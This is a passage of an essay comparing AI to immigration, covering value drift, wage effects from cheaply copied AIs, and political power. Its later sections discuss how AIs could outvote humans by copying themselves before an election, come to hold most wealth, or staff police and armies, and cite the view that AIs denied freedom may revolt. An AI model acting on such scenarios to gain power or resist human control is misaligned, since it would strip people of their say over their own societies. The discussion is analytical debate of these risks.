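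Hanson's opponents answer that human flexibility has limits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, told him, in Lantz's paraphrase, that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy that ran on the values of China in 2000 BC, though they aren't his own. Mowshowitz sees something consistent in how humans have adapted. The anthropologist Donald Brown, in *Human Universals* (1991), listed hundreds of traits he believed were present in every known society, including music, mourning and gift-giving. One commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that human values vary modestly, while an AI's values could vary along a vast number of dimensions, so treating "human or AI" as one more line between groups leaves out most of the disagreement.

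Hanson could reply that what an AI *could* want matters less than what developers will actually build. That is a fair answer for the first few generations. He could also say that the human limits depend on our bodies and brains, which genetic engineering may one day alter. He complains that people who trust future humans more than AIs "can't explain much about why", but Brown's list at least begins to explain it.

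Speed may be a better reason for treating the two differently. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who also debated Hanson, suggested that people might accept a change of one percent per generation even if it led somewhere very strange. At that rate, half of a society's original values would survive after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years for humans. If AI developers produced two generations of models a year, each trained partly on the last, the same drift would take under 35 years. Hanson responds that this objection applies to any fast change, including fast change in humans. That seems right, but AI is the main thing likely to cause change that fast.

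### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith thinks the first claim is under-argued. Hanson moves too quickly, he says, from the premise that developers will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that AIs will have values like ours. Cigarette companies show how far apart the two can be. They employed excellent chemists and marketers who understood exactly what smokers enjoyed, and they fitted into the economy very well, without sharing the smokers' interest in living to 80. An AI that sold people what they wanted would likewise have to know their values, and could use its profits for something else entirely. (Carlsmith also doubts that law would restrain AIs that held most of the hard power.)

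Carlsmith also thinks fear of difference is sometimes reasonable. If your neighbour Bob likes murder and you don't, you may reasonably keep your babies away from him because of that difference. People have often mistaken harmless strangers for people like Bob, and Carlsmith says we should be very wary of doing so again. Still, he writes, "liberal tolerance has never been a blank check". He observes that even the usual arguments against racism appeal to an underlying sameness, such as a common humanity, and that ethics always draws some line, since it has to explain why you may own a laptop but not a slave.

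When nativists said that immigrants would never share their neighbours' values, critics could appeal to the two groups' common humanity, and later survey evidence mostly supported the critics. Defenders of AI can point out that AIs learned from human writing, which is some reason to expect shared values. It is unknown whether AIs also have anything like the experience behind that writing.

Carlsmith's most interesting reply grants Hanson's second claim. Suppose that without any AI, human values would drift until our descendants built a world that was worthless to us, even after we had thought it over and fully understood it. Hanson takes this as a reason to worry less about AIs, but Carlsmith thinks we should worry about both AIs and human drift. Anyone who cares whether the future is good should want more influence over its direction if unguided drift would make it worthless.

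Hanson replies that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not stop the future from abandoning their values, so perhaps we should give our successors the same freedom. Carlsmith objects that almost any being, even one devoted to maximising suffering, would be glad that nobody prevented its own values from arising. He thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks themselves would approve of us if they understood us. He suspects they often would, and that Aristotle could have come to see slavery as wrong. But Hanson can't comfortably make this claim, since he wants to deny that reason had much to do with the change in values.

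Hanson's case is stronger when he asks what steering would involve. Mowshowitz wanted time to learn how to control future values, and Hanson answered that using such knowledge would require some form of global government, which would be enormously dangerous and which humanity has little experience with. Attempts to steer other people's values also have an ugly record. For more than a century, Canada sent Indigenous children to residential schools to replace their families' culture with that of the settlers, and its officials were sure they were improving the children. Hanson also doubts that steering can work for long. Lantz paraphrases him as thinking that it will be fairly easy to get acceptable behaviour from AIs in the near term, but impossible to guarantee anything about their distant successors.

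Carlsmith shares some of this discomfort and thinks people who work on AI safety should feel it too. But he distinguishes changing someone from influencing who comes to exist. If a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips, and you divert it to a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties, you have not brainwashed Sally. He concedes in a footnote that current training isn't much like the boulder, because developers repeatedly alter a network that already exists, which raises more serious worries about brainwashing. The Canadian comparison is therefore apt if models have moral status, and much weaker if they don't.

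Only steering all future values would require a worldwide authority, and most practical decisions about AI are much smaller. Hanson's freedom for descendants to choose what they become is also not fully available. A company that trains a model without considering its values will still give it some, through the writing it happened to collect and the behaviour its tests happened to reward. GPT-4o's ranking of lives, if it was real, probably arose this way. If a company declines to steer, the model's values depend on those accidents and the company's commercial needs, and the model has no more say in them than if the company had steered.

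## Copying, and what it does to wages

An AI with admirable values could still put people out of work. Restrictionists have long made a similar complaint about immigrants, that they may be decent people but still drive down pay. Economists have tested this claim for decades and mostly reject it, but several of their reasons don't apply when the newcomer is an AI that an employer can copy.

### Why immigrants rarely make natives poorer

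More workers need not mean lower pay, because the number of jobs is not fixed. Immigrants rent flats, buy groceries and get their hair cut, so they add to the demand for workers as well as the supply. They also tend to have different skills from natives, and workers with different skills often make each other more valuable. For example, a builder who hires two more labourers can take on another house, and then needs another electrician.

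Over the years, the amount of capital (the tools, machines and buildings people work with) also changes. *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2017), a review by a panel of scholars for the US National Academies, explains that after a sudden inflow of immigrants, each worker has less equipment and earns less, while each machine has more workers to run it and earns its owner more. The higher return leads firms to invest in more machines, and wages rise back toward their old level.

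The National Academies found that immigration has very little long-term effect on the overall wages and employment of natives. Any losses are most likely to fall on earlier immigrants, who compete most directly with new ones, and on natives who did not finish high school. Estimates by George Borjas, the Harvard economist whose work restrictionists often cite, are similar. The blog post *Borjas, Wages, and Immigration* quotes a table from his textbook in which immigration lowers native wages by 3.4 percent in the short run and not at all in the long run. For high school dropouts, wages fall by 8.2 percent in the short run and 4.8 percent in the long run.

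### The Mariel boatlift

In April 1980 Fidel Castro announced that Cubans who wanted to live in the United States could leave from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 did so within months, and roughly half of them settled in Miami. Immigrants usually move to cities that are already doing well, which makes it hard to isolate their effect on wages. But the Mariel migrants went to Miami because the boats landed in Florida and many Cuban Americans already lived there.

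The Cubans who arrived in the 1980 Mariel boatlift increased Miami's labour force by about 7 percent. Card (1989), in *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, compared Miami with Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa-St. Petersburg up to 1985, and found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of non-Cubans. Many people in Miami had believed there was an effect, and unemployment there rose from 5.0 percent in April 1980 to 7.1 percent in July, but it followed a similar pattern in the rest of Florida and the country.

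Borjas objected that Card had not looked at the workers most likely to suffer. About 60 percent of the Marielitos had not finished high school, and they increased the number of such workers in Miami by 18.4 percent. In *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017), he reported that the wages of non-Hispanic men without a diploma fell by 10 to 30 percent.

Before 1990 the survey Borjas used covered an average of only 19.5 such men in Miami each year, so he had to pool several years of data. Peri and Yasenov (2015), in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, compared Miami with a mix of cities whose labour markets had best matched Miami's before the boatlift. They found no significant difference in the wages of non-Cuban dropouts, and attributed Borjas's result to small samples and measurement error. Borjas replied that their sample was distorted because it included teenagers still at school,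 Hispanic immigrants who arrived after 1980, and women, whose share of the workforce was changing.

Clemens and Hunt, in *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves* (2019), proposed that the disagreement arose from a change in the racial make-up of Borjas's small samples, which happened at about the time of the boatlift but for unrelated reasons. If a survey starts to include more Black men, who earned less on average, the average wage falls even if no one takes a pay cut. This probably explains most of the disagreement, though a sample of about twenty men a year is too small to rule out some wage loss. Even on Borjas's figures, the harm fell on the people whose work was most like the newcomers'.

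### Who gains when wages fall

A small average effect can hide large gains and losses. In *The Economic Benefits from Immigration*, Borjas (1995) calculated how much natives gain as a group. His simple model treats immigrants and natives as interchangeable workers, holds capital fixed, and assumes natives own all of it.

When immigrants arrive in this model, the wage falls a little. The first of them adds almost as much to output as the old wage, and the last adds only the new, lower wage, but employers pay all of them the new wage. Natives keep the difference, which averages half the fall in the wage for each immigrant. As a share of output, this comes to:

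net gain = ½ × s × e × m²

Here *s* is labour's share of output, *e* is the percentage fall in wages for each 1% rise in the supply of labour, and *m* is the immigrant share of the workforce. The immigrant share is squared because a larger inflow both lowers the wage further and increases the number of immigrants on whom natives make this gain.

Borjas put labour's share of output at 0.7 and immigrants' share of the workforce at just under 0.1. He took *e* to be 0.3, meaning that 10 percent more workers would lower wages by 3 percent. The net gain to native-born people is then half of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1², which is 0.00105, or about 0.1 percent of output. In the American economy of 1995 that was about $7 billion a year, less than $30 for each native-born person.

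In the same calculation, native workers lose 1.9 percent of output and owners of capital gain 2.0 percent, so the small net gain comes with a large transfer from workers to owners of capital. If immigrants did not lower wages at all, natives would gain nothing, because the immigrants would be paid the full value of what they added. Economists dispute the size of *e*. The Cato Institute's *Does immigration reduce wages* reports that Borjas's own estimate falls from 0.33 to 0.22 when data from 2010 are added, which would make both the workers' loss and the natives' gain a third smaller.

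The National Academies panel applied a similar method to all immigrants in the United States, who do 16.5 percent of the hours worked. It estimated that immigrants have lowered wages by 5.2 percent and raised natives' total income by 0.31 percent. The panel called these figures upper limits because capital has had decades to adjust.

Barnett is therefore right that natives can lose part of their share of an economy and still be better off. But in Borjas's model the gain from immigration is tiny, and it goes to owners of capital. With AIs, both the gain and the transfer from workers to owners could be enormous. Borjas's formula works only for modest inflows, so estimating the effects of a large one calls for the textbook model of production, with the same figures.

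Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 70 and owners of capital get 30. Nine self-employed AIs then arrive for every human worker, each as productive as a human. If capital stays fixed, output rises to about 501. Human workers get 35, owners of capital get 150, and the AIs get 316. Humans as a group get 185, up from 100, but those who live on wages alone lose half their income.

### A newcomer that anyone can copy

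The number of AIs would not be fixed at nine per worker. A country that wants more nurses has to train them or persuade them to move there, but a firm with an AI that can do a job can start another copy for little more than the cost of the computer it runs on. Suppose the AI is also a perfect substitute for a human at some task, meaning that customers don't care which of them does it. Then, if AI suppliers compete with one another, no human can earn more for the task than it costs to run a copy.

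Suppose a bookkeeper processes 20 invoices an hour and charges $30 an hour. An AI does the same work equally well with $2 worth of computing. If she charges more than $2, her clients will switch, because any supplier can start another copy of the AI and undercut her. At $2 an hour she makes $16 in an eight-hour day, which isn't enough to live on if her food and rent cost $50 a day. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Another year at that rate would cut the $2 to about 15 cents.

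Immigrants could not push a bookkeeper's pay down as far as copies of an AI could. If a thousand immigrant bookkeepers moved to her city, her rate might fall to $27, but they have rent to pay too, and would look for other work long before the rate reached $2. A subsistence wage is pay that just covers the cost of keeping a worker going. For a human, that means food and shelter, but for an AI it means only computing and power.

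The forces that protect natives from low wages after immigration would also be weaker. Self-employed AIs would spend what they earned, but mostly on chips and electricity, so little of it would go to workers such as hairdressers. Grace points out that a larger human population needs more thinking done as well as supplying more of it. An AI working for someone else needs much less done on its behalf. Human and AI skills can complement each other only if the human has a skill that the AI lacks. Investors would respond to higher returns as they do now, but they could buy more AIs instead of more equipment for people.

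All this depends on AI being a perfect substitute for human workers, and people may still want a human barber or judge. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, doubts that this preference is as strong as it seems. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best human ones, knows you thoroughly, is available at any hour and never tires. He also asks whether parents would deny a sick child a far better diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. They surely would not, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to haircuts.

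### Will computing have better things to do?

Noah Smith, who writes about economics on his blog Noahpinion, argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that most people could still have well-paid work even if AI becomes better than humans at everything, because the world will never have unlimited computing.

In his example, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, and a human doctor can produce $200. The same computing could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, so using it on a patient would waste $1,000. It therefore makes sense to let the human see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it. Economists say the human has a comparative advantage in medicine because she gives up less than the AI does by practising it.

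In Smith's example, a copy costs more to run because other firms want the same computing. If engineering firms will pay $2,000 for an hour of it, nobody can rent that hour for $2 to process invoices. The cost of running a copy still limits the bookkeeper's wage, but that cost now includes what others would pay for the computing, so the limit could be high enough for her to live on.

The usual reply is that the supply of computing will grow. Once there is enough for all the engineering worth $2,000 an hour, additional computers will go to medicine, and then perhaps to bookkeeping. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million AI agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones. The American labour force is about 170 million people, who cannot work around the clock as the agents can.

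Smith answers that more AI also makes society richer, and that a richer society will find new and more valuable uses for AI, so the cost of diverting it to lesser work will keep rising. That is possible, but it requires demand for the best uses to grow at least as fast as the supply of computers, which comparative advantage cannot guarantee. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay that criticises this kind of optimism, points out that the principle ensures there is something worth trading but implies nothing about how many jobs there will be or what they will pay, since a human whose best offer is ten cents an hour still has a comparative advantage.

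People and AIs also compete for energy and land, which Smith considers the real danger. Smith's example is horses, which were still good at pulling things after cars arrived. But their stables took up valuable city land and their care took up people's time, so owners sent them to the glue factory. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies the same logic to people, arguing that if AIs are cheaper perfect substitutes, spending resources on more AIs is more profitable than using them to keep people alive.

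When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith said many readers had missed this condition. He thinks humans will keep good jobs if AIs face a limit that people don't, so he wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. The most popular argument that AIs will leave us our jobs therefore includes a proposal that resembles an immigration quota. But Smith proposes it because resources are scarce, and he would presumably say the same about any other industry that threatened to price people out of food.

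### How low wages could go

Barnett favours the comparison with immigrants, but he does not expect AIs to affect wages as immigrants do. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below what people need to survive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers at every task.)

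Barnett thinks that in the short run, AIs might multiply faster than the things they work with. The world's supply of computing doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would take an enormous effort. If labour grows much faster than railways and factories, each extra worker adds less to output, and wages drop. But AIs could also help build the factories and invent better machines, so he thinks it plausible that wages will rise for many years before they fall.

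Barnett is more pessimistic about the long run because the supply of land is fixed. In his model, if land accounts for a tenth of the value of output, wages fall by about 7 percent each time labour (including AI labour) and capital both double while land does not. After ten doublings, wages have halved. Technology has more than made up for this kind of scarcity since the Industrial Revolution, but Barnett argues that it cannot do so forever. Even 1 percent productivity growth a year would multiply output by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

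In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the survivors become scarce enough to earn more. If AIs can replace those who die, wages need not recover. Barnett hopes, as in his reply about farmland, that dividends, welfare and charity will make up the difference. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse.

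Few people today could live on their investments. Even Americans between the 90th and 95th percentiles of income get 91 percent of their money from salaries, wages and pensions, according to figures cited in the National Academies report. Without decent wages, most people would need welfare or charity, which depend on what voters and owners decide. Barnett acknowledges that humans could also lose their wealth to expropriation or revolution, and would then have no decent wages to fall back on.

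Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a milder conclusion about wages. Restrepo assumes that computing can do all valuable work and that its supply keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing (producing energy, for example), from supplementary work, which does not (perhaps live performance or hospitality). Computing eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work, though humans may still do some of it, and some supplementary work may be left entirely to humans. Restrepo says that much human work *may* never be automated, and that people will keep it only if they do it for less than the computing would cost. Fortune (2026) overstated this as the claim that most human work isn't important enough to automate.

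Wages in Restrepo's model therefore cannot exceed the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. They stay above zero because computing is always worth something. But computing keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so labour's share of income shrinks toward zero. If replacing all the world's workers took 100 units of computing and the world had 100 units, workers would get half of all income. If it had 9,900 units, they would get 1 percent, though their work and pay would be the same.

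Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. If a few of them moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they could earn at least their old wages. If they earned less than that outside, moving them would increase total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses everyone efficiently. So average pay outside must be at least as high as the old average.

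The argument works only if AIs don't compete for what the zone needs. That includes land and energy, and Restrepo concedes that his reasoning fails if AIs compete for them. He expects AI to help expand their supply, and argues that the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, which would help landowners but do little for tenants. His model can also be better for workers than his main conclusion suggests. If computing can do research, technology keeps improving, and the equations imply that wages keep rising with it even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. Barnett would say that technology must eventually stop improving, but that may be thousands of years away.

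The transition could be rough even if wages ended up higher. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is scarce, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful but new techniques are scarce, workers whose jobs can't yet be automated can earn a premium, then lose it suddenly when a technique for automating their work arrives. *The economics of transformative AI*, a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, describes a similar path for the whole economy, with wages probably rising until automation passes some threshold and then collapsing. An economist who had studied only the period of rising wages could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI affects wages the way immigration does.

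### Where the money would go

Hanson distinguishes three groups: AIs, owners of AIs or their inputs, and everyone else. The third group includes nearly everybody, so it would bear most of the wage losses that Barnett and Restrepo describe. Hanson forecasts that the other two groups would grow richer relative to the third, assuming that all three save at similar rates and suffer similar rates of theft.

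But AIs might not receive much of the money either. Hanson argues in Quillette that competition would hold AI wages near subsistence too, because it is so easy to create more AIs. An independent AI bookkeeper that charged $3 for $2 worth of computing would soon face a copy charging $2.10. Most of what clients paid would go to whoever owned the computers, the power stations and the land under them.

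Hanson concludes from this that freeing AIs would cost their owners little. An AI that earns barely more than its running costs is not worth much to own, and humans can do well by owning other assets. Freeing AIs might cost nothing if freedom made them work better. He thinks the greater danger is that people will refuse to free AIs out of fear, and that AIs which resent this will revolt.

Lukas Finnveden doubted Barnett's aristocracy comparison because he too expected AIs to earn little unless laws or strong social norms raised their pay. He also expected human wages to dwindle, but humans start out owning all the wealth, while AIs would start with nothing. On this view, the self-employed AI that invests its consulting profits in AI companies would have hardly any profits to invest.

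Barnett replied that there is nothing wrong with AIs earning subsistence wages, as most freed slaves did at first. He also thought that early AIs might do better. He suggested that if GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had owned itself and charged $20 a month, it could have paid for its hosting and had money left over. Rules that made new AIs expensive to create might keep AI wages high indefinitely. Such rules would mostly benefit existing AIs, since new copies would be their closest competitors, just as new immigrants compete most closely with earlier ones.

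Hanson thinks AIs might still accumulate wealth by means other than wages, by being more patient than humans. But if he is right about pay, the objection that AIs will ruin human wages has little to do with whether AIs are free. An AI owned by a company would undercut the bookkeeper as much as a self-employed AI would. Turning away an immigrant bookkeeper stops her from competing for clients in a country's cities, but banning self-employed AIs while letting firms run their own would leave the country's bookkeepers no better off. It would only determine who could collect the $2. Someone who wants to protect wages has to limit copying or automation, or tax the proceeds and share them.

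### Young workers in 2026

So far AI has not caused wages or employment to collapse in any country, and the best evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers. *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

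In Canada, by contrast, the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something besides AI is reducing it, and that may explain part of the decline elsewhere.

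The American and French figures resemble what economists find for immigration, with little effect on the whole workforce and a possible loss for workers whose jobs are most like the newcomers'. Firms can often hand a junior employee's tasks to an AI, while a senior colleague becomes more productive by supervising it. We would expect this pattern while AIs are imperfect substitutes for most workers. It is poor evidence about what will happen if they become perfect substitutes, because in Korinek's account wages rise until shortly before they collapse.

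If wages do collapse, those who want to welcome both immigrants and AIs may find that the AIs have removed the best economic argument for the immigrants. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* observes that the strongest case for open immigration policies has been the economic benefit of more workers, and that this case "goes up in smoke" if demand for human labour falls sharply. Voters who once saw a foreign nurse as someone who would work and pay taxes might see only another person who needed welfare. Poor countries would also lose the chance to grow rich as others did, by selling cheap manufactured goods abroad.

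## Scale, votes and divided loyalty

Besides worrying about wages, restrictionists have always feared that immigrants would buy up the country, outvote its people and answer to somebody abroad. This fear has usually been foolish, largely because immigrants have seldom come in large enough numbers to make it happen, but AIs might. Grace allows that perhaps nothing about cheap machine thinking is new in concept, but adds that "quantitative differences matter".

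Numbers matter most when a protection works up to a certain number and then fails. A group with 10 percent of the votes cannot rewrite the property laws, but the same group with 51 percent can, even if its members are no greedier than before.

### From one percent to half

Suppose AIs own 1 percent of all wealth. After inflation, their holdings grow by 20 percent a year and humans' holdings grow by 5 percent. The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth starts at 1 to 99 and rises each year by a factor of 1.20/1.05, or about 1.143. AIs own half when that factor, compounded over *t* years, reaches 99:

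t = ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.05) = 4.595 / 0.1335 ≈ 34 years

Human wealth has by then grown by a factor of 1.05 to the power of 34.4, which is about 5.4.

| Year | AIs' share of wealth | Human wealth (start = 1) | What humans can buy of something in fixed supply (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 100 |
| 18 | 10% | 2.4 | 91 |
| 34 | 50% | 5.4 | 51 |
| 51 | 90% | 12 | 10 |
| 69 | 99% | 29 | 1 |

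An optimist like Barnett would point to the third column and say that humans lose only relative to AIs. Humans as a group get richer every year, and a family that started with $100,000 and kept pace with the average has about $536,000 when AIs reach half.

A critic would point to the last column, which assumes that the price of anything in fixed supply rises in line with total wealth. Total wealth has grown nearly elevenfold by year 34, so humans with five times as much money as before can afford about half as much coastline. The same applies to anything else people must outbid others to get, such as advertising time before an election. People who care mostly about medicine and holidays should side with the optimist, and those who care about land or political influence have reason to side with the critic.

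The early years would also be misleading. In year 18, AIs own only a tenth of everything and humans are more than twice as rich, so anyone still warning of the danger would look silly. Over the next 33 years, the AIs' share rises to nine-tenths.

The result depends most on the gap between the growth rates. If AIs' holdings grew by 10 percent a year instead of 20, they would take 99 years to reach half. If competition held AIs' pay near the cost of computing, as Hanson and Finnveden expect, they might have nothing to invest and never leave the first row. Humans could also slow AIs' growth by taxing them, for as long as humans controlled the tax system. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes criticising the idea that humans will slowly lose influence, suggests that people could easily tax AI wages at more than 50 percent and share out the proceeds.

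Immigration works on a different scale. Suppose a country admits newcomers equal to 1 percent of its original population every year, roughly the U.S. rate between 1900 and 1910. This inflow adds the same number of people each year, whereas invested wealth compounds. Leaving births aside, the newcomers would make up a quarter of the total population after 34 years and equal the original population after a century.

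Over a hundred years, many of the immigrants' children and grandchildren would marry natives, and a large part of the population would descend from both groups. By then it would make little sense to ask which group had the majority. Nothing comparable would mix human and AI holdings, except perhaps shared ownership of companies.

### Institutions that count heads

Some institutions give every person an equal share of something, such as one vote or one basic income. They work because producing an adult takes nine months of pregnancy and about eighteen years of costly upbringing, so people don't have children to win elections. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what would happen if the same institutions covered digital minds, meaning machines with experiences and wishes that might matter for their own sake. Because software is easy to copy, the number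 of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as the human population grows in centuries.

Voting would be the first institution to fail. In a city of 100,000 voters, an AI with citizenship could rent computers, start 100,001 copies of itself the week before an election, and win. Shulman and Bostrom note that under ordinary democratic principles a digital supermajority would also control welfare payments and the system of property rights. The humans in the table, five times richer than before, would then keep their wealth only if the AI majority allowed it.

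Basic income is the usual answer to lost wages, and it has the same weakness. Suppose a country of one million people has $20 billion a year to share, or $20,000 per person. If 99 million digital minds qualify on equal terms, everyone gets $200. A digital mind might manage on that, but a person would starve. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most from it would be worse for humans, because a sum that keeps a person alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

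In *Questions about and Objections to* "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", David Mathers replies that governments could probably pay humans more because humans need more to survive. Welfare systems already do this for people with disabilities. But any fixed ratio eventually fails if digital minds can multiply without limit. If each human gets a hundred times as much as each digital mind, each human's payment in this example recovers to about $10,050, but it falls to $198 once there are ten billion digital minds.

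Shulman and Bostrom see two possible responses. A society could favour humans over digital minds with an equal or greater claim, or it could limit how fast digital minds reproduce, or it could do both. If a government did these things to people, we would call the first discrimination and the second an attack on reproductive freedom. They also ask whether advocating such discrimination would be like promoting a doctrine of racial supremacy, which is close to the charge of nativism.

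Their best answer is to imagine humans with the same abilities. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and take out a baby every few minutes, governments would surely restrict it, perhaps by requiring permits or a bond from parents for each child's upkeep. If people could duplicate themselves as adults, constitutions would change to stop the rich from buying elections with "voting-clones", perhaps by making the original share its vote with the copies.

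A rule of that kind is not nativist, because it applies to anyone who can copy themselves, whatever they are made of. It also leaves AIs free to trade and own property. But it is hard to decide what counts as a copy. Identical twins start from the same genes, but they get a vote each because they live separate lives. Two copies of an AI could make the same claim after ten years in different jobs. A company could also get around the rule by training a million slightly different models instead of copying one.

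A country could avoid the problem by letting AIs own property but not vote, as it does with companies. Some countries already treat human migrants this way. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, yet citizens keep control because foreigners rarely become citizens and can lose the right to stay. This arrangement harms the migrants. Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* that a democracy must either offer its guest workers citizenship or not bring them in. Someone who agreed, and who thought AIs had moral status, would have a principled reason to keep self-employed AIs out, based on respect for them rather than hostility.

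A monopoly on voting also doesn't guarantee much influence. Grace observes that until now every person has been born with one brain's worth of thinking and has reserved some of it to work out what is in their own interest. Voters already struggle against professional political spin, and they would struggle more if the other side could buy a million times as much thought.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. They think humans might find this at least 90 percent as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. This is at least arithmetically possible, since a 0.01 percent share would be worth as much as everything humans own today once total wealth had grown ten-thousandfold. At the growth rates in the table, humans would fall to that share after about 103 years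 and would be about 155 times as rich as at the start. Mathers objects that the 90 percent figure doesn't follow from a large economy alone, and he seems right, since it depends on how much people value land, status and control. Shulman and Bostrom say the harder task is keeping such a bargain in force once digital minds outnumber and outpace humans.

### Whether states look after people they don't need

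*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that even if humans keep every vote, votes are only part of what makes governments serve their people. States also need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and most of what they do relies on citizens complying without force. The paper cites the historian Charles Tilly for the view that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

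Even dictators depend on people to some extent, because police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. If AIs did most of the work, they would generate most of the tax revenue, and they could staff the police and the army. The government would then lose little by neglecting its citizens, and the citizens could no longer threaten it with strikes or revolt. Elections might continue, but ministers would rely on AIs to draft the laws and explain them.

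The paper's main evidence is the rentier state, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue and doesn't need to tax its people much. Such governments tend to be less accountable. But Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has enormous oil wealth and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. This suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and pay income tax, so its case doesn't fully test whether those institutions would survive if the state no longer needed its people's work or taxes.

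Welfare may not solve the problem. If people lose their wages and the state supports them from taxes on AI, they will rely on a government that no longer needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. Barnett's hope that dividends and welfare will replace wages therefore depends on politics staying healthy under conditions that would weaken it.

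The economist Tyler Cowen calls the paper one of the smarter arguments he has seen but is far from convinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he points out that any single person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society. Yet societies rarely unite against anyone but criminals, because people don't collude that well. He sees no real argument that enough AIs would collude against humans, and he expects AI to be cheap and widely owned, with plenty of checks and balances.

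Cowen is right that most of us are safe without being indispensable, but each of us is safe partly because everyone else is in the same position. Voters who let the government seize one pensioner's house would have to worry about their own. AIs would have no such worry about a law that hurt only beings who need food. This argument works against Cowen only if AIs have a say in the law, or if their owners no longer fear for themselves.

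*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concentrates on those owners. If humans still own the capital, the income from AI goes to humans, though probably to a small number of them. The author accepts that governments might stop caring about ordinary citizens, but cannot see how the presidents and chief executives in charge would also lose power unless their AIs were working against them. With trustworthy AI advisers, these leaders would foresee the loss, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. The author thinks the more likely danger is a few people gaining extreme power. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho shares this worry. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he expects elites who no longer need workers to have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income.

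Whether the power goes to AIs or to thirty billionaires may make little difference to someone who lives on wages, but it matters a good deal for the charge of nativism. Anyone who opposes AI because it would free the rich from needing everybody else is afraid of other humans, most of them fellow citizens. Immigration has rarely raised this worry as fully, since employers who replaced native workers with foreign ones still needed workers.

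Another critic, Petr Jedlička (2026), argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* makes people too passive. Its feedback loops all push society toward catastrophe without serious opposition, when history suggests that people would notice, organise and change the course of events. His example is the welfare state, which governments built partly to head off socialist revolution. But those governments feared workers because they needed their labour, so resistance would probably work best early, while strikes could still cause disruption.

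### Harari's AI immigrants

In January 2026 Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, told leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos that their countries would soon face an immigration crisis with AIs as the immigrants. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) gives the transcript. Harari granted that AI immigrants would bring benefits by working as doctors, teachers and even border guards who stop human immigrants. He then listed the usual complaints, that immigrants take jobs, change the culture and may be politically disloyal. "I'm not sure that's true of all human immigrants," he said, but he was sure it would be true of AIs.

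He argued that the AIs would probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China. He asked whether each country would recognise AIs as legal persons, and what it would do if America recognised millions of them and they started companies that wanted to trade abroad.

Nativists have often accused immigrants of foreign loyalty, and they have often been wrong. In 1942 the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. Officials had judged their loyalty by their ancestry, which proved a poor guide. In 1983 a federal commission reported no documented case of espionage or sabotage by any of them. Thousands of Japanese Americans fought for the United States during the war, some while their parents were held in the camps.

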